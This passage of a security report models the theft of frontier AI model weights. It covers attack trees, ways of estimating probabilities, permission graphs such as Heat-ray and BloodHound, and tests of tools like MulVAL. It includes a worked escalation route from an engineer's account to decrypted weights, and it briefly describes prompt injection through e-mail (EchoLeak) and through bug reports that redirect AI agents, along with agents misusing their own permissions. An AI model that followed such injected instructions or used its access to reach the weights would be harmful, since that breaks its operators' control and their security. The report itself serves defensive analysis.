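A report that names only the cheapest path leaves out these differences. With the invented figures, the second copy is the best target for hackers on a budget. A well-funded buyer without technical staff and the service that fears exposure would both choose the insider. An employee who can already read the weights needs only e. If the lab removed every second copy, only the hackers would have to change their plans. RAND also has doubts about cost as a measure, which is another reason not to rely on one ranking.

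### Where the numbers come from

Real leaf values are hard to get. Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, observed that organizations often have data for only some steps, or for a node higher up the tree, and that the data may conflict. Their method accepts values at any node and searches for leaf values that fit. For example, a lab might know from exercises how often an intruder with a staff account reaches a readable copy, but not how often this happens through extended permissions rather than a second copy. The lab can enter the combined figure without specifying the split.

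In *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, an article for the International Test and Evaluation Association, Bryant (2025) recommends that analysts estimating probabilities try historical and design data first, then simple statistical models, and direct expert judgment last. He demonstrates these sources on a fictional drone.

#### Historical data

Bryant estimates the insider threat from a study that found 83 confirmed cases of insiders passing out information between 1985 and 2017. He divides by a US military and civilian workforce of 2 to 3 million and gets about one insider per million people. To be cautious, he assumes nine in ten are never caught, which raises the rate to one in 100,000. If 50 people hold an encryption key, the probability that one of them is an insider is 0.0005.

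The same calculation for the 20 people who would be able to copy weights under RAND's third security level gives 0.0002. The reference tree uses 0.1 for recruiting an insider, which is 500 times as high. Both figures could be reasonable, because they measure different things. Bryant's figure is a base rate for people in a large workforce becoming spies, and the 83 cases match one per million only as a yearly rate. The tree's figure, at leaf c, is the chance that a recruitment attempt succeeds when an attacker picks the most promising employee and offers $900,000. A base rate doesn't belong in the tree, because the other leaves also assume that somebody is making an attempt.

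Incident records have a similar problem. *How hard can it be?* derives likelihoods from MITRE's ATT&CK by counting how often recorded campaigns used each technique for a given purpose. This measures how popular a technique is, but MITRE does not record how often it succeeds. A technique that everyone tries and that fails 99 times in 100 could rank above one that almost always works. The records also contain only attacks that somebody discovered and published. The counts can help a team decide which leaves to examine first, but they can't supply the success probabilities.

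#### Vulnerability scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a known flaw in the next 30 days. Neither gives the chance that a particular attacker will succeed against a particular lab, and neither covers flaws that nobody has reported.

*Forecasting the risk of software choices* (2024) forecasts new flaws to account for unreported ones. It converts a program and the libraries it depends on into an attack tree, in which a flaw in any of them is enough for an exploit, and calculates the chance of an exploit within a given period. This method suits the software that loads weights onto servers, because that software may depend on many libraries. If 100 libraries each had an independent 1% chance of a usable flaw in a year, the chance of at least one such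 flaw would be 63%.

#### Expert judgment

Where data are missing, Bryant prefers building a simple model of experts' judgment to asking them about each leaf. He surveyed cyber-test specialists on how likely an attacker who controls one component is to succeed against another. The 45 questions covered every combination of three factors: the attacker's aim, the robustness of the component, and the quality of the engineering process. An earlier version with more factors would have needed 720. A regression on the answers gives the attacker's probability of success against any such component, which is 0.30 in Bryant's example. He cites research showing that such models usually outperform the experts whose answers they use, partly because people answer the same question differently at different times.

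The remaining leaves need direct estimates. Experts tend to be overconfident, so Bryant asks them for a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value, such as 1% to 15% instead of 7%. He reports that after training, about 85% of people can give ranges that contain the true value about 90% of the time. That training relies on questions with known answers, and almost nobody has had their estimates about covert state operations checked that way.

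#### Red-team results

A lab can test some leaves directly by having a red team attempt them. This is the most direct measure of success probability, but the samples are small. If a red team takes over a staff account in 3 attempts out of 10, the best estimate for a is 0.3, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. With the other leaves unchanged, that interval gives a chance of theft between 0.08 and 0.32. The result also applies only to attackers like the red team, so a test by ten skilled professionals with a month to work is weak evidence about an OC5 operation with 1,000 people.

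### How errors and dependence spread

When the leaves have ranges instead of single values, the root has a range too. For most attributes, raising one leaf's value never lowers the root's, so an analyst can find the root's range by calculating the tree once with every lower limit and once with every upper limit, as Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues showed. If each cost in the reference tree could be anything from half to double its listed value, the cheapest theft would cost between $175,000 and $700,000.

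Those limits assume that every estimate is wrong in the same direction, and comparing them can make two attacks look harder to rank than they are. The route through extended permissions would cost between $275,000 and $1.1 million, which overlaps heavily with the range for the second copy. But the two routes differ only in b, which ranges from 150 to 600, and d, which ranges from 50 to 200. Those two ranges barely overlap, so the second copy is very probably still the cheaper route.

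Adding leaves also makes it more likely that at least one range is wrong. *QuADTool* (2024) tracks both the width of each range and the probability that the true value lies outside it. With five independent leaves whose ranges are each 95% reliable, the probability that at least one range is wrong is up to 23%. Without independence, it is up to 25%. With 50 independent leaves, it is up to 92%, so the calculation guarantees almost nothing about the root, although the root's range may still be right.

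Fuzzy numbers are another option. A fuzzy number gives each possible value a degree of plausibility, so an expert can rate 7% as most plausible and 15% as barely plausible without claiming to know a full probability distribution. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) presents a general method for using fuzzy numbers in attack trees.

Bryant instead uses Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a value for each leaf from its distribution, calculates the root's value, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the root's value exceeds a given level, which is more useful to a lab than the two extremes.

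To decide which estimates to improve, Bryant calculates each leaf's elasticity, which is the percentage change in the root divided by a small percentage change in the leaf. For the probabilities in the reference tree, the elasticities are 1.00 for e, 0.71 for a, 0.25 for d, 0.21 for c and 0.09 for b. On this measure, the lab should study the data transfer (e) first and the insider (c) fourth.

However, elasticity doesn't account for how uncertain each leaf's estimate is. If the lab is fairly sure that e lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of theft ranges from 0.14 to 0.21. If c could be anything from 0.01 to 0.4, the chance ranges from 0.14 to 0.28. The insider estimate, c, then deserves attention first, even though the root is less sensitive to it.

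Dependence between steps can matter more than an error in the probability estimate for any one step. Suppose a small team monitors both staff accounts and outgoing data, and is overstretched half the time. When it is overstretched, step a succeeds with probability 0.5 and step e with probability 0.9. When it is not, each succeeds with probability 0.1. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.5, as in the reference tree. But the chance of theft is 0.463 when the team is overstretched and 0.018 when it is not, which averages to 0.240, compared with 0.174 if the steps were independent. An attacker who can tell when the team is overstretched will wait until then and have a 0.463 chance of success.

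The arithmetic is the same if the monitoring never varies but the analyst doesn't know whether it is good or bad. A simulation should therefore draw the quality of the monitoring first and then choose values for both leaves to match, because drawing a and e separately would ignore that both depend on the monitoring.

Bryant's formulas also assume independence, and he leaves testing the method on real, complex systems to future work. He still makes one strong argument for using numbers, which is that a series of tests can contradict a predicted 7% chance of success, but no test result can prove a "moderate" chance wrong. For weight theft, a lab could run such tests of account takeovers or attempts to move dummy files out, but not of an attacker recruiting its staff for $900,000.

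## Graphs of identities and permissions around cloud-hosted weights, from 2009

So far, this report has given a single price to leaf b of the reference tree, extending a staff account's permissions to the weight store. In a real lab, that leaf covers many routes, and most need no software flaw, so a scan for flaws would miss them. An intruder with an engineer's credentials can do whatever the lab deliberately allows that engineer to do, and can often use one right to gain another. MulVAL could reason about accounts and file permissions, but administrators had to enter them by hand. In 2009, researchers at Microsoft built a graph directly from the permissions.

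### One login that leads to many others

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) coined the term "identity snowball attack" for a way of spreading through a network. When Alice logs in to a computer, it stores a ticket that lets it act on her behalf, so that she doesn't have to keep entering her password. An intruder who controls the computer can use the ticket too. If Alice is an administrator on ten other machines, the intruder can take those over, wait for other people to log in there, and use their rights to go further, all while the login system works as designed.

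Heat-ray represents this with four kinds of edge, each running from a node to something it can control:

- from a machine to an account that has logged in to it
- from an account to a group it belongs to
- from an account to a machine it administers
- from a group to a machine its members administer

The researchers built a graph with 4.5 million edges from 8.5 days of records at one organization with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. They sampled 1,000 machines that somebody had logged in to and found that an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others from 981 of them. This assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines. On a sample of 100 machines, the researchers also tried the assumption most favorable to the defender, that each ticket disappears right after login. The median intruder still reached over 700 machines within a day.

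Heat-ray then proposes permissions to remove. It has no single target to protect, so it looks for small sets of edges whose removal splits the graph into large separate parts. An administrator accepts or rejects each proposal, and the program learns which kinds of permission people need for their work. Ten rounds took less than three hours. Dunagan and colleagues compared the result with simpler rules:

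| Method | Machines, out of 1,000, that lead to over 1,000 others |
| --- | --- |
| No changes | 981 |
| Let each powerful account log in to one machine only | Over 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from 167 large groups | Over 503 |
| Both rules together | Over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The simple rules do worse because they judge each account or group by its own connections, while the danger of a permission depends on what an attacker can reach through it. But the table only counts reachable machines in a graph of one organization. The researchers accepted proposals according to guidelines they had worked out with its administrators, and nobody attacked the network before and after to test the effect. A 96% reduction would be of little use to an AI lab if one of the remaining 41 machines led to the weights. With a single asset to protect, the lab would do better to look for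 a minimal cut.

### BloodHound's edges and queries

BloodHound, first released in 2016, made such graphs a routine tool for attacking and defending Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts. Programs called collectors read the directory and load what they find into a graph database. *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (Robbins, 2025) explains how BloodHound's developers decide what to include. The first version had three kinds of node (users, computers and groups) and three kinds of edge, and Robbins attributes much of its early success to how well these connected. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges*, part of the official documentation, now lists more than 50 kinds of edge that an attacker can follow in Active Directory alone, and others for Microsoft's cloud. Some edges link an account in the office network to its counterpart in the cloud, so an attack can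 cross between the two.

Every edge runs in the direction of control. A user gains a group's rights by belonging to it, so the edge runs from the user to the group. The reverse edge would be misleading, because controlling a group doesn't by itself give control of its members. Each edge is a prediction of what the access system will allow and leaves out how the system decides.

Some predicted routes are wrong because the Active Directory collector doesn't gather firewall rules and the model leaves out rules that explicitly deny access. Robbins defends both choices from experience with hundreds of corporate networks, where internal barriers and "deny" rules were rare. A lab that has isolated its weight store differs from those networks, so the graph could show it routes that a firewall blocks.

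Analysts mostly use the graph for three kinds of query:

- Reachability. A search outward from an account finds everything its thief could control. A search backward from the weights finds every account that leads to them, which is usually more useful to a lab.
- Shortest paths. BloodHound finds these with Dijkstra's algorithm and measures length in hops, as *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022) describes. The reasoning, according to *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021), is that a shorter path takes less time and offers fewer chances to fail.
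- Choke points. These are the places where a defender can block the most paths. Suppose that 200 engineers can administer one build server, and only that server leads to the weights. Removing one engineer's right protects against the theft of one account, while removing the server's right protects against the theft of any of the 200.

The number of hops is a crude measure of difficulty. Following a group membership takes no effort, since the account already has the group's rights, but using someone else's login may mean waiting days for that person to log in. A path with five hops can therefore be easier than one with two. Weighting each edge by attacker effort and probability of success, as Phillips and Swiler did in 1998, would fix this if anyone could estimate those values for thousands of permissions.

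A lab may be unable to remove a choke point it has found. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) notes that blocking an edge means revoking access or adding monitoring, and may need an audit first. This may be one reason so many paths remain. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks had at least one path to the most privileged accounts and resources.

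### From directories to cloud roles

In a cloud service, programs have identities as well as people. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a while, so that a training job, for example, can read its data without a password. Around cloud-hosted weights, a graph would need at least these nodes:

| Node | How it can lead to the weights |
| --- | --- |
| Staff account | Changes code, starts jobs or takes on roles |
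| Build or deployment service | Determines what code runs under other roles |
| Training job | Saves snapshots, and reads them after a crash |
| Inference job | Loads the weights to answer customers' requests |
| Storage | Holds the encrypted weight files |
| Encryption key | Makes those files readable |
| Backup | Holds another copy, often under a different role |
| Partner's account | Brings in an organization whose own permissions the lab can't see |

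The edges are harder to list than the nodes. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 operations in Amazon's cloud to find those that can pass permissions from one identity to another. They grouped these operations into 219 templates of five types:

- An identity asks the access system to give it more permissions (15 templates).
- It gets another service to change someone's permissions (149).
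- It joins a group or takes on a role that already has them (6).
- It runs code under another identity (42).
- It creates or resets another identity's credentials (7).

Given a configuration, their program first works out every permission each identity holds by passing permissions along the existing links until nothing changes. It then looks for sequences in which one permission makes it possible to gain the next. In their running example, based on the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, a server's role could take on a second role with access to storage.

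None of the four earlier tools or methods that Hu and colleagues compared fully covered any type. PMapper, which follows chains of users and roles, covered none of the templates in three types that together account for 198 of the 219. The share of actual attacks it misses could differ from 90%, since intruders may use a few templates far more than the rest. Hu and colleagues' own program found every escalation that the other tools missed in their tests, although they created most of the test cases themselves. The comparison is still a good reason to check which edges a tool can draw before trusting it when it finds no path.

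### From an engineer's account to the weights

The following graph of an invented lab has eight nodes. The lab stores its weights encrypted, and a separate key service decrypts them for roles with the right permission.

```
1  engineer        ──> build service     can change the code it runs
2  build service   ──> backup role       installs the backup program
3  build service   ──> test role         runs software tests under this role
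4  backup role     ──> encrypted file    may read it, to copy it elsewhere
5  test role       ──> use of the key    may decrypt small test models
6  inference role  ──> encrypted file    may read it, to load the model
7  inference role  ──> use of the key    may decrypt it, to load the model
8  encrypted file AND use of the key ──> readable weights
```

Each permission has a sensible purpose. The backup program has to copy the weight file but not read its contents, so its role can't use the key. The test role needs the key only because somebody encrypted the small test models with the same one, and that role can't read the storage that holds the frontier weights. The inference role needs both the key and access to that storage, so the lab guards it closely, and neither the engineer nor the build service can change what runs under it.

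An intruder who takes over the engineer's account can still get the weights. They change the code in the build service, which gives them the backup role and the test role. They use the backup role to fetch the encrypted file and the test role to have the key service decrypt it. These two roles look harmless separately, and the intruder doesn't need the role that the lab guards.

The first three edges involve running code under another identity. A tool that doesn't model that type of edge would find no route from the engineer.

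#### Why path search gets the answer wrong

In an ordinary path search, arriving at a node by any one edge is enough. Line 8 requires the attacker to arrive at two nodes, and an ordinary graph has no way to express that. Whoever builds the graph has to choose an approximation. One option is to treat anyone who can read the file as able to read the weights. Another is to draw an edge to the weights only from roles that hold both permissions. Both give wrong answers:

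| Attacker starts with | Reading the file is enough | One role must hold both | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer's account | Reaches weights | No path | Reaches weights |
| Backup role | Reaches weights | No path | Can't read them |
| Test role | No path | No path | Can't read them |
| Inference role | Reaches weights | Reaches weights | Reaches weights |

The first approximation wrongly flags the backup role. It correctly flags the engineer, but for the wrong reason, which matters when the lab chooses a fix. Removing any one of edges 1 to 5 stops the engineer's attack. Edge 5 is probably the easiest to remove, since the lab only has to encrypt the test models with a different key, but a graph that ignores the key would show no benefit from this change. The second approximation does not show the engineer's attack.

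BloodHound handles some conditions of this kind by adding edges after it has collected the data. SpecterOps gives the example of two permissions on a Windows domain that are harmless alone but together allow a well-known attack. BloodHound leaves both permissions out of its path search and adds a new edge for an account that has both. Robbins describes a more elaborate case with certificates, where one edge summarizes several settings and permissions. A defender could not tell from that edge alone what to fix, so the tool can also display the settings and permissions it summarizes.

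This method would catch the inference role but might miss the engineer. In Robbins's illustrative query for certificates, an account can hold its permissions directly or through groups. The engineer holds neither permission directly or through groups, but controls two other identities that hold one each. To find that attack, the program has to combine everything an attacker can reach. BloodHound's list of edges for Microsoft's cloud includes one for getting keys from a key store, but none for having both a key and the file it encrypts.

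#### Hypergraphs and logical rules

A hypergraph allows one edge to join more than two nodes. In *SPEAR*'s version, an attack edge has a set of source nodes {n₁, ..., nₖ} and one destination, and the attacker needs all the sources. Line 8 is then a single edge from {encrypted file, use of the key} to readable weights. *CloudLens* (2024) gets the same effect in a graph of cloud attacks by making each action a separate node, with a link from every condition the action requires.

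A rule in MulVAL's style can express it too:

```
canRead(attacker, Weights)
  if canFetch(attacker, File), canUse(attacker, Key),
     decryptsTo(File, Key, Weights)
```

A program can search such a graph in rounds, as with a monotonic attack graph. It gives each edge a counter of the sources the attacker still lacks, and follows the edge when the counter reaches zero. If the attacker starts with the engineer's account, the first round adds the build service, the second the backup and test roles, and the third the encrypted file and the use of the key. The counter on line 8 has then fallen from two to zero, so the fourth round adds the readable weights. The search processes each link only once, so it is about as fast as an ordinary path search.

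Some hypergraphs don't solve this problem. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) uses edges that join a type of user, a type of resource and a policy, which accurately records the conditions for one permission. But its access paths are still chains, such as from Alice to a developer role to a storage folder. To represent the need for a second permission on a different resource, an analyst would have to add a constraint.

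The two permissions don't have to exist at the same time either. A thief who copies the encrypted file in March can decrypt it in June if they have gained use of the key by then and the lab hasn't retired it. The thief could therefore get the weights even if the March and June graphs each showed that nobody could reach both the file and the key.

### Permissions that the data leave out

#### Rights that exist for a limited time

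Many organizations let staff turn on a powerful role for a short time instead of holding it permanently. This reduces what a thief can do with a stolen account, but also makes the role easy for the collector to miss. If an engineer turns on a role for two hours each week, a collector that runs once a week at a random time will find it active about 1% of the time (2 hours out of 168). Daily runs would find it in about 8% of weeks. It is better to record who is *eligible* to turn on the role and what approval they need. Robbins lists eligibility among the things BloodHound's users look up for roles in Microsoft's cloud.

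Logins are temporary in the same way. Heat-ray kept every login from its 8.5 days of data as a permanent edge, so a path can combine a login on Monday with a right granted on Friday. *Practical Graph Optimisation* puts times on the edges, so an attacker can use a login only while it exists. This is more accurate, but a defender who relies on it has to be confident that Monday's login won't happen again.

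#### Partners and credentials in the wrong place

A collector reads the lab's own directory and cloud accounts. If a partner's account can take on a role at the lab, the graph shows that access as a single edge but omits the partner's staff, machines and suppliers. The lab can add the partner as a node and assume an attacker already controls it, which is pessimistic but doesn't require the partner's data.

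Such a route can run through several companies, as a theft in August 2025 shows. Attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce, and used them to copy large volumes of customer data. According to Salesloft, the company behind Drift, the attackers were looking for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British think tank RUSI, includes the theft among its examples of stolen credentials.

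The last step would be missing from almost any permission graph, because the access system has no record of cloud keys left in customer records, scripts or configuration files. Anyone who reads such a key can use it. A lab would have to search its code and documents for these keys and add an edge from each place it finds one to the account the key opens. In the example graph, an old script containing a key for the test role would give everyone who can read the script half of what they need.

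#### Copies outside the cloud

A collector for the cloud doesn't detect copies on a customer's premises, a researcher's own server or a backup disk. Each copy needs its own node for the readable weights, with edges from the people and machines at that location. Hurel and colleagues note that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and that the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Even a complete graph of Meta's own permissions would have ended where those researchers received their copies.

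An analyst can enter such nodes by hand. BloodHound has accepted nodes and edges from other systems since it added the OpenGraph feature. But SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Graph Theory* warns that the tool's standard path search doesn't cover these additions, so analysts have to write their own queries.

### Service accounts and AI agents

Only one identity in the example graph belongs to a person. The build service and the three roles run without anyone present to notice a strange login prompt or approval request. A graph that starts only from staff accounts would miss an attacker who steals a program's token, as the thieves did with Drift, so the backward search from the weights should cover every kind of identity.

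AI agents, meaning AI systems that use tools and take actions for their users, need nodes as well. As with other programs, their outgoing edges depend on their credentials and tools. An agent that can change the code in the build service would have the same edge 1 as the engineer. If it uses the engineer's account, the two look the same in the graph, and revoking the agent's access also revokes the engineer's. Giving each agent its own account with fewer permissions avoids both problems.

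The incoming edges are less familiar. Ordinary programs take instructions from whoever controls their code or settings, but an agent can also act on text it reads. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found a vulnerability called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to its user's files and messages. As Hurel and colleagues describe it, an outsider could send an e-mail with hidden instructions, and Copilot would process the message and leak private data to an external server. In a graph, this is an edge to the assistant from anyone who can e-mail its user, and no permission system lists it because nobody granted it.

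If the example lab had a coding agent that read bug reports from the public, an attacker could begin the route to the weights by putting instructions in a bug report, without stealing an account. This edge is uncertain because the agent may ignore the instructions or a filter may remove them. The analyst could estimate its probability of success from red-team tests, but the estimate would probably change with each new version of the agent.

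A long attack path also offers less protection if an attacker can use agents to automate each hop rather than work it out by hand. Hurel and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 disclosure that a criminal had used the company's coding agent to automate reconnaissance, credential collection and network entry, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations.

An agent might also misuse its permissions without any outside attacker. Hurel and colleagues treat this as a separate category, model misbehavior, and concentrate on human attackers and accidents. An analyst can model such misuse without adding edges to the graph, by starting from the agent's node and checking whether the weights are reachable, as for an employee.

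### Outside evaluators

Labs also give independent organizations access to their models to test for dangerous abilities. A report by Hurel and colleagues, supported by Google, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. It distinguishes three levels of access. The first lets the evaluator only send queries and see the answers. The second adds partial access to the model's internals, or the ability to fine-tune it. The third gives full access, including to the weights.

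In a permission graph, an evaluator at the first level gets an edge to the query interface, from which there should be no path to the files. An evaluator at the third level may get an edge directly to the readable weights, which also gives a path to anyone who can take over that evaluator's account. The report recommends physical security keys for logins and environments that don't allow exports. In such an environment, the evaluator could work with the weights, but an attacker would still need a way to move the data out (leaf e).

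The report proposes credentials that expire automatically, end-of-project checklists and searches for dormant evaluation accounts to address access that outlasts its purpose. It rates this risk as high for access to the computing infrastructure, which it describes as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Yet its risk matrix marks lingering access as "not applicable" where an evaluator can read the model's internals. The report bases its ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and calls them indicative. A permission graph would show a risk here, because an evaluator's account that can still read the weights a month after the project ended is one hop from them. A lab can find such accounts by searching backward from the weights and checking each outside account it finds against the end date in its contract.

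## Tests of trees and graphs against people and live attacks, from 2009

An attack graph can be consistent with its rules and still predict the wrong route, and a team can draw a tidy attack tree that omits the branch an intruder would use. Mathematical proofs can't reveal either problem. Researchers have looked for both by watching people search for threats and by comparing a tool's predictions with attacks on a live network.

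### People looking for threats

Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared attack trees with misuse cases in *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification*. A use case describes how someone is meant to use a system, and a misuse case describes how someone could abuse it. For a weight store, "an engineer loads a model" is a use case and "an intruder copies the model" is a misuse case. The student participants did better with attack trees.

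*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. Like the students, the practitioners tended to find more threats with attack trees. But Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, report that this difference was not statistically significant, so it would be weak evidence by itself. The types of threat also differed, because misuse cases drew attention to threats from earlier stages of development.

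Replications have not always confirmed similar findings. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which a visual method of risk assessment worked better than a textual one for identifying threats. When the researchers repeated it with similar procedures, the two methods were statistically equivalent. A lab therefore has some reason to use attack trees, but not enough to rule out misuse cases, which may be more useful while engineers are still deciding which tools can read the weight files.

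A longer list of threats is better only if the threats are real. Mbaka and Tuma designed an experiment in which participants judge which threats on a list are real. The list covers two common software tasks, and half of its threats are bogus. In one bogus threat, an outsider without an account submits code to a repository whose protection rules prevent it. The researchers count both the real threats that participants reject and the bogus ones they accept. They first tried the experiment on 41 master's students, who had four and a half hours of training, to improve it before using it with practitioners. The method requires researchers to know the right answers in advance, and nobody has a list of them for a state's attack on an AI lab.

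*An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* compared graduate students with security experts. A bow-tie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. As a group, the students performed about as well as the experts on a well-defined, familiar system, but they concentrated on preventing the event. Student experiments can therefore show whether a notation helps people list threats. They are a poorer guide to weight theft, because few students know how a frontier lab stores its models. Defending the weights also depends partly on responding after an intruder gets in, for example by revoking an account while the transfer is still running.

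Other experiments test whether people can read the diagrams. In *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024), Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues found that 25 participants understood attack-defense trees well. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, but also cites an earlier study of fault trees and attack graphs in which people with technical training did much better than those without it. Gerritse (2026) showed 36 people the same model as a tree and as a graph, and compared how they identified the goal, listed the paths and interpreted the countermeasures.

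These results matter to a lab that wants managers or building staff to check its tree, but someone can understand every node and still not notice a missing branch.

### MulVAL against two attacking teams

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with what attackers achieved in two days. They knew of no earlier test of an attack graph tool against observed attacks. The closest was a 2011 study that checked whether changes in MulVAL's output matched changes in seven servers.

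The exercise used more than 1,000 virtual machines. The researchers monitored 199 of them, which belonged to eight fictitious organizations. Some organizations had only a few computers, while others had several internal networks separated by firewalls. Scripts simulated the staff, based on the recorded habits of 17 real office users. The simulated staff opened every attachment and clicked every link, and the researchers entered this weakness into MulVAL.

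Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, attacked for 48 hours in November 2012. They were looking for secret keys hidden on some of the machines, without knowing which, and used only public tools and known exploits. They logged 134 attempts to break in and gained administrator-level control of 40 machines.

MulVAL received the network configurations, the firewall rules and the results of a vulnerability scanner called Nexpose. It then searched for every way that an attacker on the internet could run code on each machine, and found 495,360 paths. The table compares its predictions of administrator-level control with the outcome:

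| MulVAL's prediction | Compromised | Not compromised | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 |
| Total | 40 | 159 | 199 |

The teams compromised 29% of the machines in the "impossible" row, but only 8% of those in the "possible" row. MulVAL correctly classified 6 of the 40 machines that were compromised (15%) and 85 of the 159 that were not (53%). It did worse than chance, since predictions unrelated to the attacks would have put about 16 of the compromised machines in the "possible" row instead of 6.

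Overall, MulVAL was right about 91 of the 199 machines, or 46%. Predicting that no machine would be compromised would have scored 80% but would have identified none of the compromised machines, so the two rows are more informative than the overall score.

#### Missing flaws and a wrong rule

The teams got into all 34 "impossible" machines through flaws that Nexpose had not reported. When Sommestad and Sandström added these flaws by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted only 7 of the 34. For the other 27, it predicted that an attacker could run code, but only with lesser rights.

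The remaining error came from how MulVAL modelled the flaws. In its model, a flaw exploitable over the network gives an attacker some user's rights, and only a flaw exploitable from the machine itself gives administrator rights. But all the flaws that Nexpose missed could give administrator rights directly. With both problems corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 compromises according to the article's results section, or all but one according to its conclusion.

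A cruder fix is to treat a machine as exposed if an attacker can run code on it with any rights. This also catches all 40, but it flags the vast majority of the machines that were not compromised, so an administrator would learn little about where to start.

The teams got into 24 of the 40 machines through a single Windows flaw that the scanner missed, so the compromises were not 40 independent tests of MulVAL. The percentages might have been quite different on a network without that flaw. The test is strong evidence that this combination of tool and scanner can fail badly, but only weak evidence of how often it does so elsewhere.

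The 74 machines that MulVAL wrongly predicted would be compromised are harder to interpret, because a team's failure to break in within two days doesn't show that an attack is impossible. On these machines, the attackers mostly guessed passwords, e-mailed malware or tried flaws in web applications, and they rarely attempted the reliable exploits in MulVAL's paths. Sometimes they scanned a machine and found nothing they thought worth trying.

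#### Was the test fair?

Sommestad and Sandström partly accept the objection that the exercise mainly tested the scanner. But even if the scanner had reported every flaw the attackers used, MulVAL would still have missed 27 of the 40 compromises. Researchers had also promoted attack graphs as practical because a scanner could supply the data. Earlier work had found that scanners detect only about half the vulnerabilities in a network, and Sommestad and Sandström did not expect the scanner that MulVAL's developers recommend to do better.

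Another objection is that an attack graph shows what is possible rather than what is likely. That could explain why the teams did not compromise 74 of the machines, but not how they compromised 34 that MulVAL marked as impossible to compromise. A tool designed for the worst case should also have assumed that a network flaw might give an attacker administrator rights.

The networks were unusually vulnerable, and some machines had gone without updates for a decade. But old, well-known flaws should have been easier for a scanner to detect. Sommestad and Sandström advise caution and call for more tests, since the attackers, the tool, the scanner and the networks could each have affected the result.

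The two causes need different remedies. A programmer can change the rule about administrator rights, which will improve every later analysis. But the scanner's omissions differ between networks, and an administrator can't add a flaw that nobody has noticed.

### Experts judging the output

Asking experts whether a tool's output looks right takes far fewer resources than having two teams attack 199 machines. Researchers evaluated CySeMoL, the Cyber Security Modeling Language, with a form of Turing test in which an expert judges a tool's work alongside human work. The thesis *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* applied the same method to CySeMoL's successor, P²CySeMoL, which uses a model of a system's architecture to predict how attackers could get through it.

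The test system was a generic model of an industrial control system. Four security experts and the tool each worked out attack paths for a given scenario. The paths were put into a standard form, and a fifth expert graded how probable they seemed. The thesis concluded that the tool's assessment was as probable as the experts', which agreed with the earlier result for CySeMoL. The thesis was a collaboration between the engineering company ABB, where the fifth expert worked, and members of the team behind the tool.

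This is a small test. If one judge ranked five sets of paths at random, the tool would avoid last place four times out of five.

A larger panel would make the grades more reliable, but they still wouldn't measure accuracy. A judge grades only the paths provided, so omitting the path an intruder would take doesn't lower a tool's grade. An expert who read MulVAL's paths in the Swedish exercise might have found them all plausible without learning that the tool was wrong about 34 other machines.

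Experts can also miss a tool's mistake because they share it. If the tool models attackers as entering through the office network, and the experts expect the same, they will find its paths convincing even when real intruders use a supplier's maintenance connection. The risk is greatest when the tool's probabilities come from surveys of similar experts, because the test then mostly measures whether experts agree with one another. Expert review is still a good way to catch obvious errors, such as a path along a connection that doesn't exist.

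AI tools that draw attack trees raise the same problem. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a system that uses several AI agents to generate trees and links the trees' steps to catalogues such as MITRE's ATT&CK. In the paper's evaluation, the system produced 240 attack steps covering 89 techniques, and its proposed countermeasures scored 0.68 in a panel's assessment. The paper offers these figures as baselines for future systems, not as a comparison with an existing one. Such a tool could save a lot of time, since the paper estimates that one manual session takes several people from different teams 90 to 120 minutes. But neither the number of steps nor the panel's score shows how many of the steps would work, or which steps are missing.

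### When the attackers are stronger

The Swedish teams were professionals, but they had only two days and public tools, far less than OC3 hackers would have, let alone an OC5 operation.

A stronger attacker would make some of MulVAL's 74 false alarms correct. But the 34 wrong predictions of "impossible" would remain wrong, and some of the other 85 "impossible" predictions would probably become wrong too. Suppose a stronger team had also compromised half of the remaining machines in each row of the table. The share of "possible" machines compromised would rise from 8% to 54%, which would make the tool look much better, but the share of "impossible" machines compromised would also rise, from 29% to about 64%.

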